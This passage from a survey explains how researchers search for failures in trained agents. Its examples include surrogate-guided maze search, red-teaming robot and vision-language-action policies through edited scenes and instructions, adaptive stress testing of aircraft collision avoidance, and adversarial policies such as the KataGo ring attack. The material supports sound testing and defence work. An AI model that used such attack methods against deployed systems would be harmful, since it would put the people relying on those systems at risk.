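3. Divide the provisional archive into regions and pick one maze at random from each.
4. Run the agent on those mazes and place each in the real archive according to what the agent actually did.
5. Retrain the surrogate on all the results so far and return to step 2.

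The surrogate makes its prediction in two stages. One network takes the maze and predicts how often the agent will visit each square. A second network uses the maze and this map of visits to predict the path length and the other quantities used in the archive. The path length is closely tied to the total number of visits, so the map from the first stage already provides most of the information needed to predict it.

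Unlike the predictor of Uesato and colleagues, this surrogate is trained on runs of the finished agent. It can therefore learn about a weakness that appeared late in training, which a predictor trained on the log might miss. If it wrongly predicts that the agent will fail on some maze, the next round of runs corrects it. However, this approach requires many more runs of the finished agent, and the surrogate can learn about failures only if the agent fails in some of them.

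Bhatt and colleagues also tested the method on levels of a Super Mario game. The table shows how many levels each version had to evaluate to reach a fixed archive score. For mazes, the target score amounts to about 10,500 archive cells filled with solvable mazes.

| Version | Mazes evaluated | Mario levels evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Full DSAGE | 33,930 | 2,464 |
| No prediction of visits | 42,817 | 2,769 |
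| No prediction of visits, and every level in the provisional archive evaluated | 85,329 | 10,000 |
| No surrogate | 100,000 | 5,760 |

At 50 episodes per maze, full DSAGE used about 1.7 million episodes, roughly a third of the 5 million used by the search without a surrogate. This reduction is far smaller than the factors in the thousands from the Humanoid experiment, but the tasks were different. Uesato and colleagues were looking for one failure, while DSAGE had to fill thousands of cells.

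The third row shows that a surrogate can make a search worse. In Mario, the simplest version needed more evaluations than the search with no surrogate. Evaluating every level in the provisional archive used up the budget in a few large batches, which left few chances to correct the surrogate's errors. In the maze experiments, sampling from the archive allowed about 220 rounds of correction instead of six or seven. Even then, the full version's predictions of path length were off by 97 steps on average, out of a possible 648. The predictions are accurate enough to suggest which mazes to try, but not to replace running the agent.

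#### Stuck among very few walls

One maze in the archive has very few walls, but the agent gets stuck in the top half and runs out of time. Another is cluttered and has several dead ends, but the agent reaches the goal. Using different agents in a 3D environment, Ruderman and colleagues had found the same mismatch between how hard a maze looks and how the agent performs.

An observation by Parker-Holder and colleagues may explain DSAGE's example. Their successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, which is to keep your left hand on the wall and walk until you reach the exit. This works in a maze whose walls are all connected, but a wall follower can circle an isolated piece of wall forever. A tester could check this explanation by adding a wall that joins the isolated piece to the border and seeing whether the agent then reaches the goal.

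That kind of follow-up matters because different cells in an archive can reflect the same weakness, so the number of failing cells is not a count of separate bugs. For example, a failing maze with 30 wall squares and one with 60 occupy separate cells even if the agent is circling an isolated wall in both.

The player in the Mario experiments was A\*, a hand-written planning algorithm that searches ahead for a good sequence of moves, so the results are not evidence about learned policies. The archive did reveal differences in the planner's behaviour. In one level, for example, a staircase trapped Mario and the planner had to jump repeatedly to get out.

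### Robots that work from camera images

For a robot that works from camera images, the environment configuration is the whole scene, including the objects, their positions, the lighting, the table and the cameras. Hardware trials are slow, and some scenes would endanger people or equipment, so researchers try to predict failures from edited images, generated video or simulation, then check a sample of the predictions on a real robot.

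Most of the policies in this work learned by imitation, meaning they were trained on recorded demonstrations of the task. Such a policy never acts during training, so there is no log of early failures that a tester could use to train a failure predictor. Its failures may also have different causes from those of an agent that learned by trial and error, so results about one kind of policy may not apply to the other.

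#### Predicting failure from one edited photograph

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that picks up objects from a table. They trained two policies by imitation on more than 3,000 demonstrations from an automatic motion planner. They then chose 12 changes to the scene: three colours of lighting, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person standing near the table, and a different table height.

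Their method predicts the failure rate in a changed scene without running the robot there. An image generator edits photographs from the start of ordinary episodes, for example by adding a black bin beside the objects, and a second model rejects edits that don't match the instruction. The policy processes each edited photograph, and the method measures how far the policy's internal representation lies from those of its training images. It flags the photograph as an anomaly if that distance exceeds a threshold. Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary scenes, so Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary photographs. The predicted failure rate for a changed scene is the share of 100 edited photographs that the method flags.

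They compared the predictions with more than 500 hardware trials, at least 20 for each combination of change and policy. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. For the first policy, the method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce success far more than having a person nearby. Success fell from about 65% to about 10% with the table at a different height, and hardly changed with a person nearby. Someone guessing from the training data might have expected the opposite, since the demonstrations already varied the objects' positions.

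The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by 10 percentage points on average for the first policy and 19 for the second. With 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points even if every prediction were exactly right. The first policy's gap is close to that, but the second's is about twice as large, so Majumdar and colleagues are too generous when they describe it as roughly within the noise of 20 trials.

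The method also misses failures in scenes that closely resemble the policy's training images, because it predicts success in such scenes. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid failed in roughly this way, since it fell after starting in ordinary poses. The method also can't detect changes that a camera doesn't show, such as an object that looks the same but is heavier. It ranks a list of changes that people wrote, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest expanding the list around the worst ones as future work.

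Such a list does not transfer reliably between robots. The method predicted that blue lighting would be among the three changes most harmful to the first policy. But in *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots that perform many tasks, policies kept success rates of 90–100% under different shadows and colour temperatures and across a 500-fold range of light intensity. They were much more sensitive to the position of the wrist camera. The transfer that Ruderman and colleagues found between maze agents may therefore depend on how similar the agents' training was.

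#### Generating the whole episode as video

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would record after a given series of movements. The generated video can show what the robot would do next, which a single photograph can't. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, and the video model then generates the result. After eight seconds of this, a person watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. The policies controlled a two-armed robot and had again learned from human demonstrations.

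The team tested four kinds of change by editing the first image: a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up. They then recreated the scenes with real props. For their strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although this is based on only a few kinds of change. The study used more than 1,600 real trials across eight versions of the policy.

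The predicted success rates were consistently too low. The generated videos sometimes contained impossible events, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A failure in a video may therefore be an error in the video model's output, so a tester has to confirm the failure before attributing it to the policy.

Generated episodes show how a policy fails. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana. To look for dangerous behaviour, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and used a language model to filter them. In one of these scenes, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the team rebuilt the scenes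 with real props, but these two examples don't show how many of the other predicted hazards would have turned out to be false.

#### Reshaping the object

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the shape of the object rather than the scene. Their search picks a few points on a digital model of an object, such as a USB plug, and pulls them in different directions, bending the surrounding surface smoothly. A physics simulator runs the policy on each new shape from many starting poses. The search keeps the shapes that cause the most failures, alters some of their points and repeats the process. This saves hardware trials but still requires running the policy in simulation for every candidate.

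One of the policies Goel and colleagues tested had learned to insert plugs by reinforcement learning in simulation. They 3D-printed two of the shapes it failed on and tried each one 40 times on a real robot arm.

| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% |
| First altered shape | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second altered shape | 45% | 55% |

With 40 attempts, differences of this size between simulation and hardware could be due to chance. After further training on the first altered plug, the policy inserted it in 90% of real attempts, so the original failures came from the policy and not from an impossible task.

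Goel and colleagues saw similar drops with a separate network that proposes grasps for household objects and was trained on example grasps, not by reinforcement learning. On a real robot arm, its success rate fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

These failures were easy to find. In simulated grasping tests on 22 objects, random deformations cut success by 65% relative to the original shapes, and the guided search increased the drop to 76%. The policies were broadly vulnerable to changes in shape, and guidance mainly helped find worse examples sooner. When the search was limited to small deformations, grasping success still fell by 58%, so the failures did not depend on heavily distorted objects.

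#### Searching the whole scene

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the archive to robot policies in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Zhao and colleagues tested three such models, all trained by imitation, on simulated tasks such as picking up the bowl next to a plate. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the light source, and the colours of the table and reflections. If a change would make the instruction false, such as by moving the bowl away from the plate, the method shifts the objects back just far enough to make it true again.

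Zhao and colleagues derived their axes from the policy, whereas Bhatt and colleagues used wall counts and path lengths. They recorded the activity in the policy's network at the start of each episode and compressed it to two numbers, which determine the scene's cell in a 100×100 grid. The grid therefore separates scenes by how the policy represents them, but the compression keeps only about half of the variation in activity, so some distinct scenes will share a cell.

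The search runs the policy four times on each scene and rewards high failure rates in cells where it has found few failures before. The table compares the scenes this search found with those from random changes and from a search that maximised failures without an archive. For each original model, the table gives the success rate when the model was rerun on a held-out sample of the scenes.

| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
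|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96.8% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Small random changes | 29.2% | 56.3% | 77.4% |
| Search without an archive | 27.9% | 45.8% | 55.0% |
| Q-DEG | 54.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% |

The lower three rows include only scenes on which the model had both failed and succeeded in its first four runs, so they don't show success rates over all altered scenes. For π0-FAST, random changes produced many severe failures, and Q-DEG's scenes were milder. The archive helped most with π0.5, the most robust of the three models, where Q-DEG found more usable scenes than either alternative. This fits the earlier experiments, in which guidance helped more when failures were harder to find. But all three methods found hundreds of failing scenes within 800 attempts per task set, so none of these failures is as rare as the humanoid's falls.

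Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing the 25 settings uniformly from their full ranges. The policies then failed so consistently that the same number of runs produced no usable scenes for π0-FAST, about 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and about 179 for π0.5. Policies usually fail when scenes are far enough from the training distribution, so a search that rewarded only failure could score highly just by choosing such scenes.

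To prevent that, Q-DEG gives a scene a score of zero if all four runs fail. This rule removes scenes that may be impossible, but it also removes some of the most serious failures. If a policy fails 90% of the time on a feasible scene, there is a 66% chance that all four runs fail and the search discards the scene. For mazes, a simple algorithm can check whether a route exists, so DSAGE could keep mazes that its agent never solved. Testers have no equally simple way to check whether a robot arm could have picked up the bowl.

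*Eva-VLA* (2025) optimises object positions, lighting and printed patches placed in the robot's workspace. Its score includes how far the robot's movements depart from its usual ones, which provides a gradual signal before the task fails. This signal can mislead because a robot may have several good ways to pick up the same bowl. Zhao and colleagues also describe a companion method, Q-DIG, which keeps the scene fixed and searches for instructions that describe the task accurately but still make the robot fail.

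## Searching over the behaviour of opponents, from aircraft simulations to Go

A tester sets up a maze or tabletop scene before the agent starts acting, but other drivers, pilots and game opponents act throughout the episode. A failure may depend on what they do partway through, so the tester can take control of one of them and search for behaviour that makes the agent fail.

Two players who learn at the same time are difficult to train, because each keeps changing in response to the other. A tester does not have this problem. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out, an agent that has stopped learning is simply part of its opponent's environment. Let P be the rules of the game, which give the probability of the next state s′ when the opponent takes action a and the agent takes action b in state s. If the agent follows a fixed policy π, the opponent faces

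P_opp(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b).

With the agent frozen, its reply is another chance event in the opponent's environment, like a gust of wind. (If the agent has a memory, the state s has to include it.) The opponent is then the only learner, so the tester can train it with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, rewarding it when the agent fails. The tester has to be able to run the agent but does not need to see its weights. Freezing the agent is also realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then deploy it unchanged.

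An opponent trained this way chooses an action at every step, so it can react to what the agent has just done. It can start from an ordinary position and steer the game into an unusual one through legal moves, which shows that the unusual position can arise in play. This search takes much longer. Uesato and colleagues found a fall in a few dozen episodes using their predictor, whereas training an opponent takes millions of time steps.

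### The most likely route to a near-collision

In 2015, Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search over a whole episode. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account and applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions when aircraft come too close to each other. The search controls whatever the simulator would normally leave to chance, such as sensor errors and pilots' responses, and the tests include no hostile pilot. It looks for a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

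A search that can choose any disturbance can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. At each step, the search receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total is the most probable.

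If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, a disturbance of k standard deviations lowers the total by k²/2 compared with no disturbance. One gust of 6 standard deviations lowers it by 18, while four gusts of 2 standard deviations together lower it by 8. If both sequences end in a near-collision, the search will prefer the four smaller gusts, which are about 22,000 times more likely.

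The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its time on the branches that have scored well so far. An aircraft simulator has too many hidden parts to set directly, so the search picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator at every step. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter, which lets the search return to a promising point without access to the simulator's internal state.

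Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was due to replace, and searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. This excludes encounters that neither system could have resolved. They reported their findings to the developers while ACAS X was still under development.

### Opponents that win without playing well

Gleave and colleagues dropped the requirement that the behaviour be likely, so their adversarial policies could do anything the rules of the game allowed. They tested simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies or older versions of its opponent. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The others were a penalty shoot-out and two versions of sumo wrestling, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots.

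The tested agents had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In the running game, the normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Adversaries in the penalty shoot-out also won without standing. In humanoid sumo, falling over loses the game, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one of the three tested wrestlers fell over while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponent.

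The adversary needed a posture selected by the search to cause these failures, because strange behaviour alone was not enough. Opponents that moved at random or did not move at all won less than 1% of the running and sumo games, although they won as many as 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs.

To find out how the posture worked, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, typical reading for the blocker's position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The table shows how often the blocker won.

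| Blocker | Runner can see the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

The runner did worse when it could not see a normal blocker, but became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversary. The adversary must therefore have won by affecting what the runner observed, since a physical obstacle would have worked at least as well against a runner that could not see it. The runner still observed the other body's actions correctly, unlike in the literature on observation attacks, where the sensor readings are altered.

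In sumo, the adversaries did much worse in matches between four-legged robots than in matches between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes. A humanoid opponent controls 24 observed joint positions, while a four-legged one controls 15. The explanation is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the two bodies also differ in balance and shape.

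Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the new adversaries had to physically block the runner instead of confusing it.

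### A superhuman Go program

The simulated wrestlers were not very good, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

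KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs suggested moves and an estimated chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to evaluate possible continuations, and the number of positions searched is measured in "visits". The version under attack was comparable to a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits.

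Wang and colleagues' adversary used the same kind of tree search, but it predicted its opponent's replies by querying KataGo's own network. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent will play the moves it would choose itself. The adversary needs access to the outputs of KataGo's network but not to its weights.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against early versions of KataGo, moved to later ones whenever it was winning often enough, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used. Uesato and colleagues had used weaker versions of an agent for the same reason.

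Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. It then passed as well, which ended the game while it was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A short piece of code that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change reduced the adversary's win rate to zero.

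Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture, when the ring can no longer be saved.

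| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the patch, so the patch did not create the weakness. The last two are rough because they come from only 50 games each, and the true rate behind the 72% could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Even so, KataGo lost more often than it won at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware. Extra search is of limited help because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search discovers the mistake only if it looks ahead as far as the capture.

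Although the attack took 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, it did not produce a better Go player than KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo but loses easily to human amateurs, while KataGo beats every human who plays normally.

#### A weakness that people can exploit by hand

One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone. Others have since used the method against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

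The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it played as if they would reply like KataGo. A person could adapt to the different replies and exploit the same weakness, so a low win rate for an attack developed against one program is poor evidence that another program is safe. The programs shared a weakness, much as several navigation agents failed in the same simple mazes.

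Wang and colleagues also tested adversaries against versions of KataGo from different stages of its training. An attack that worked on the final network also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack on that very early network did not work well on the later ones. This is direct evidence about the assumption behind the failure predictor, because it shows that some weaknesses of weak agents disappear and that a strong agent can have weaknesses its early versions lacked. A log of KataGo's earliest games would have been little use for predicting the ring attack, but a log that began a quarter of the way through training might have been useful.

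### Three attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

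*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested three defences. The aim was a program that makes no game-losing mistakes a human would avoid, and that an attacker cannot beat with a small amount of training.

The first defence was Wu's training on attack positions, which had more than doubled by then. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it for nine rounds. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this network might have learned a local test for whether a group is safe that breaks down on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts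 of the board directly. At 32,768 visits they estimate that it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The December 2023 figure for 65,536 visits comes from the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
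| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
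| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack relies on the rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than on a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's plain-language account, shows KataGo offering the adversary two stones for no good reason and planning to capture one back. The rule makes the recapture illegal, so a group of the adversary's that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Training the adversary took only 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

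After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier adversaries. But the rings that beat it next differed from the old ones in ways a human defender would hardly notice, such as the size of the group inside. The program had evidently learned to handle many particular rings without learning the general rule, which people can teach to a novice.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack on undefended KataGo had quickly progressed to beating heavy search. If that adversary had been the only test, the nine rounds might have looked like a success. But the final round's adversary won 42% of games against 16 times as much search, so the first adversary's low win rate reflected its own limits rather than the program's safety. A failed search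 is weak evidence of robustness unless several searches with different starting points fail.

The vision transformer result counts against Wu's explanation, at least as a complete one. The original adversary had not trained against the transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own blind spots has no incentive to build or attack rings, so its misjudgement of them is never corrected. A mixed design may still help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024), which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, significantly reduced the ring adversary's average success rate from about 70%, though Tseng and colleagues note that it remains vulnerable.

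### Go programs in 2026

KataGo remains extremely hard to beat in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1 in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. Most observers had still expected Shin to lose, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game he avoided fights, secured territory and protected his lead.

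The best player in the world therefore needed a head start to beat KataGo by sound play. With the ring attack, a much weaker player had beaten an earlier version even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Go players measure strength in handicap stones, and by that measure KataGo is far weaker against an informed attacker than in ordinary play.

KataGo released a transformer-based network in August 2026. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here: better analysis for everyone* that the network plays significantly better and misreads fewer complicated fights. It may also judge rings better, but Tseng and colleagues' much smaller transformer lost to rings too, so we can't assume the new network is safe until someone has trained an adversary against it.

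### Starting positions in simulated football

An adversary usually settles on one way of winning. To find a variety of mistakes, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, returned to searching over starting positions and used a range of existing opponents. They used their method, MADRID, to test TiZero, an agent that learned eleven-a-side simulated football over 45 days of large-scale training. TiZero controls each of the ten outfield players with a separate copy of its policy.

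A starting position consists of 42 numbers, the coordinates of 20 outfield players and the ball. Like DSAGE, MADRID uses an archive, which has one cell for each combination of a reference policy and one of 160 areas of the pitch where the ball can start. The 51 reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple hand-written bots. The search picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and stores the result if it scores higher than the position already in its cell.

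The score is called regret. In principle, regret is the difference between the result the best possible policy would achieve and the result the agent achieves. Nobody knows the best policy for football, so MADRID substitutes a reference policy R for it:

regret = V(R, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores first, −1 if B scores first, and 0 if neither scores within 128 time steps. Both terms of the regret use matches that start from the same position against the same opponent, TiZero. The regret is 1 if the reference policy scores in all four of its runs and neither side scores when TiZero plays itself. It can exceed 1 if TiZero concedes goals when playing itself, and the search found one position with a regret of 1.75.

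A high score shows that some policy could do better from that position, so the position is not hopeless. Lee and colleagues compared two collision avoidance systems for the same reason. However, regret depends on the reference policies, so MADRID cannot detect a mistake that all 51 of them share with TiZero.

Averages over four runs are also noisy. If both sides were equally likely to score first from some position, the reference policy would still score first in all four runs one time in 16. A search that keeps the highest scores will collect some of these lucky results, so a developer should rerun a position before treating it as a weakness.

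On random positions, average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is better than all the reference policies. After the search, the archive contained high-regret positions all over the pitch. In about 90% of them, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero, and the reference policies scored against it about 70% of the time. Later versions of TiZero exposed more severe weaknesses than earlier ones.

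Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring games and identified several kinds of error:

- TiZero often passes to a teammate who is clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. From the same position, the reference policy keeps the ball and scores.
- From some positions, it shoots into its own goal.
- Its players always sprint, and they try to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one game, a single opponent walked slowly past three defenders and scored.
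- It shoots from narrow angles when a few more steps would give it a better view of the goal.
- It keeps the ball when a teammate is better placed. Even the easiest of the hand-written bots makes that pass.

Only the own goals resemble KataGo's strange collapses. The other errors are gaps in basic tactics that self-play did not correct, presumably because a team that always sprints never faces walking opponents when it plays against itself.

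### Rare by accident, common under attack

KataGo's weakness seems to be very rare in ordinary games. Enthusiasts and professionals had trained with the program and used it for analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attack. The evidence for TiZero is less clear. Its average regret on random positions was near zero, but a small share of those positions could still have had very high regret, and positions with players scattered at random over the pitch are not representative of real matches.

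Suppose that a ring of stones that KataGo misjudges appears by chance in one out of 100,000 ordinary games. Someone who plays ten games a day would see one about every 27 years. An opponent who knows the attack can produce the ring in almost every game, so the average failure rate p no longer describes the risk when an opponent chooses the situations.

The amount of computation the search requires does not offer much protection either, because only the first attacker has to run the search. Wang and colleagues needed more than 2,200 days of computation on a single graphics processor to find the ring attack, but a person could then learn it from the game records.

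The probability of a failure matters when nobody is trying to cause it, and an adversarial policy doesn't show how likely the failure is. A car that deliberately rams other cars would defeat even a perfect driving policy, which is why Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For accidents, Lee and colleagues' preference for likely disturbances is the better guide. An adversary can still discover a weakness that ordinary behaviour might trigger. For example, any football team might slow down with the ball, though few people would build a ring on a Go board by accident. A tester should therefore check whether ordinary behaviour could trigger each weakness the adversary finds.

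## From 2022: fuzzing and evolutionary search guided by reward

Training an adversary takes millions of time steps, and training a failure predictor requires a log of earlier failures. A tester who has only the finished agent and a simulator can still use the reward, which the simulator already computes at every step. An agent that collects unusually little reward is probably failing or close to failing. Starting in 2022, several groups of software engineers published search methods based on this idea.

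Many of these searches are forms of fuzzing, a common way to find bugs in ordinary programs. A fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, such as image files, flips some bits in one of them and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the file. If the program doesn't crash but runs code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps the file in a pool and alters it again later. A policy has no separate lines of code for separate situations, so a fuzzer for agents needs another way to decide which tests to keep.

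### How MDPFuzz works

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) guides its search toward configurations that lower the agent's total reward or lead it through an unfamiliar sequence of states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical model of an agent and its environment that underlies reinforcement learning.) The tester needs neither the network's weights nor the training log. Pang and colleagues saw this as an advantage over the failure predictor, which they expected to be poor at finding new kinds of failure because it learns from old ones.

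The search changes only the starting configuration:

1. Draw random configurations for two hours, run the agent on each and store them in a pool with their total rewards.
2. Run the agent again from a slightly altered copy of each configuration. Divide the change in reward by the size of the alteration to get the configuration's sensitivity.
3. Pick a configuration from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. Alter it slightly, check that the result is valid, and run the agent.
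4. If the agent crashes, record a failure. Otherwise, add the altered configuration to the pool if its reward was lower than its parent's or its sequence of states was unfamiliar.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 12 hours.

Suppose moving a car's start by 0.1 units changes the total reward from 100 to 60. The sensitivity is 40/0.1, or 400. If the same move from another start changes the reward only from 100 to 99, the sensitivity there is 10, and the search will pick the first start 40 times as often. A start with high sensitivity may be close to one from which the agent fails.

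To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates how probable a run's states s₀, s₁, s₂, … are in light of the runs so far:

density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

One statistical model estimates the probability of each state, and a second estimates the probability of each pair of consecutive states. Dividing a pair's probability by that of its first state estimates how common it is to go from the first state to the second. A run with a density below 0.01 counts as unfamiliar. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a run has a density of 0.008, so the search keeps its configuration and updates both models. Similar runs then have a density of about 0.048, and the search no longer keeps their configurations unless they reduce the reward. Calculating the density took a quarter of a second regardless of the size of the pool, whereas comparing a run directly with 1,000 stored runs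 took 54 seconds.

Pang and colleagues tested five systems, two of which had not learned by reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over three 12-hour searches.

| System under test | How it learned | Tests run | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the CARLA driving simulator | Reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| Car in CARLA | Imitation | 3,167 | 88 |
| ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system | Labelled examples | 161,543 | 136 |
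| Coop Navi, three agents that must reach landmarks without colliding | Reinforcement learning | 531,200 | 81 |
| Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot on rough ground | Reinforcement learning | 6,602 | 124 |

Two hours of random sampling produced only one collision for the first car, while about one in 21 of the fuzzer's tests ended in a collision. However, the 162 collisions may include many near-copies. A parent test stays in the pool after one of its altered versions crashes, so the search can alter it again and produce almost the same crash.

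Pang and colleagues also ran the search without the familiarity measure, so a configuration was added to the pool only if it led to a lower reward. This version found far fewer failures. On ACAS Xu, it found almost nothing new after four hours, while the full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours. They took this as strong evidence that looking for unfamiliar behaviour helps.

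### What the replication found

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tried to reproduce these results and found serious bugs in the published code. In Coop Navi, the pool stored a reference to the live simulation instead of a copy of the starting positions, so after each run the fuzzer was altering the episode's final state instead of its start. In Bipedal Walker, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing.

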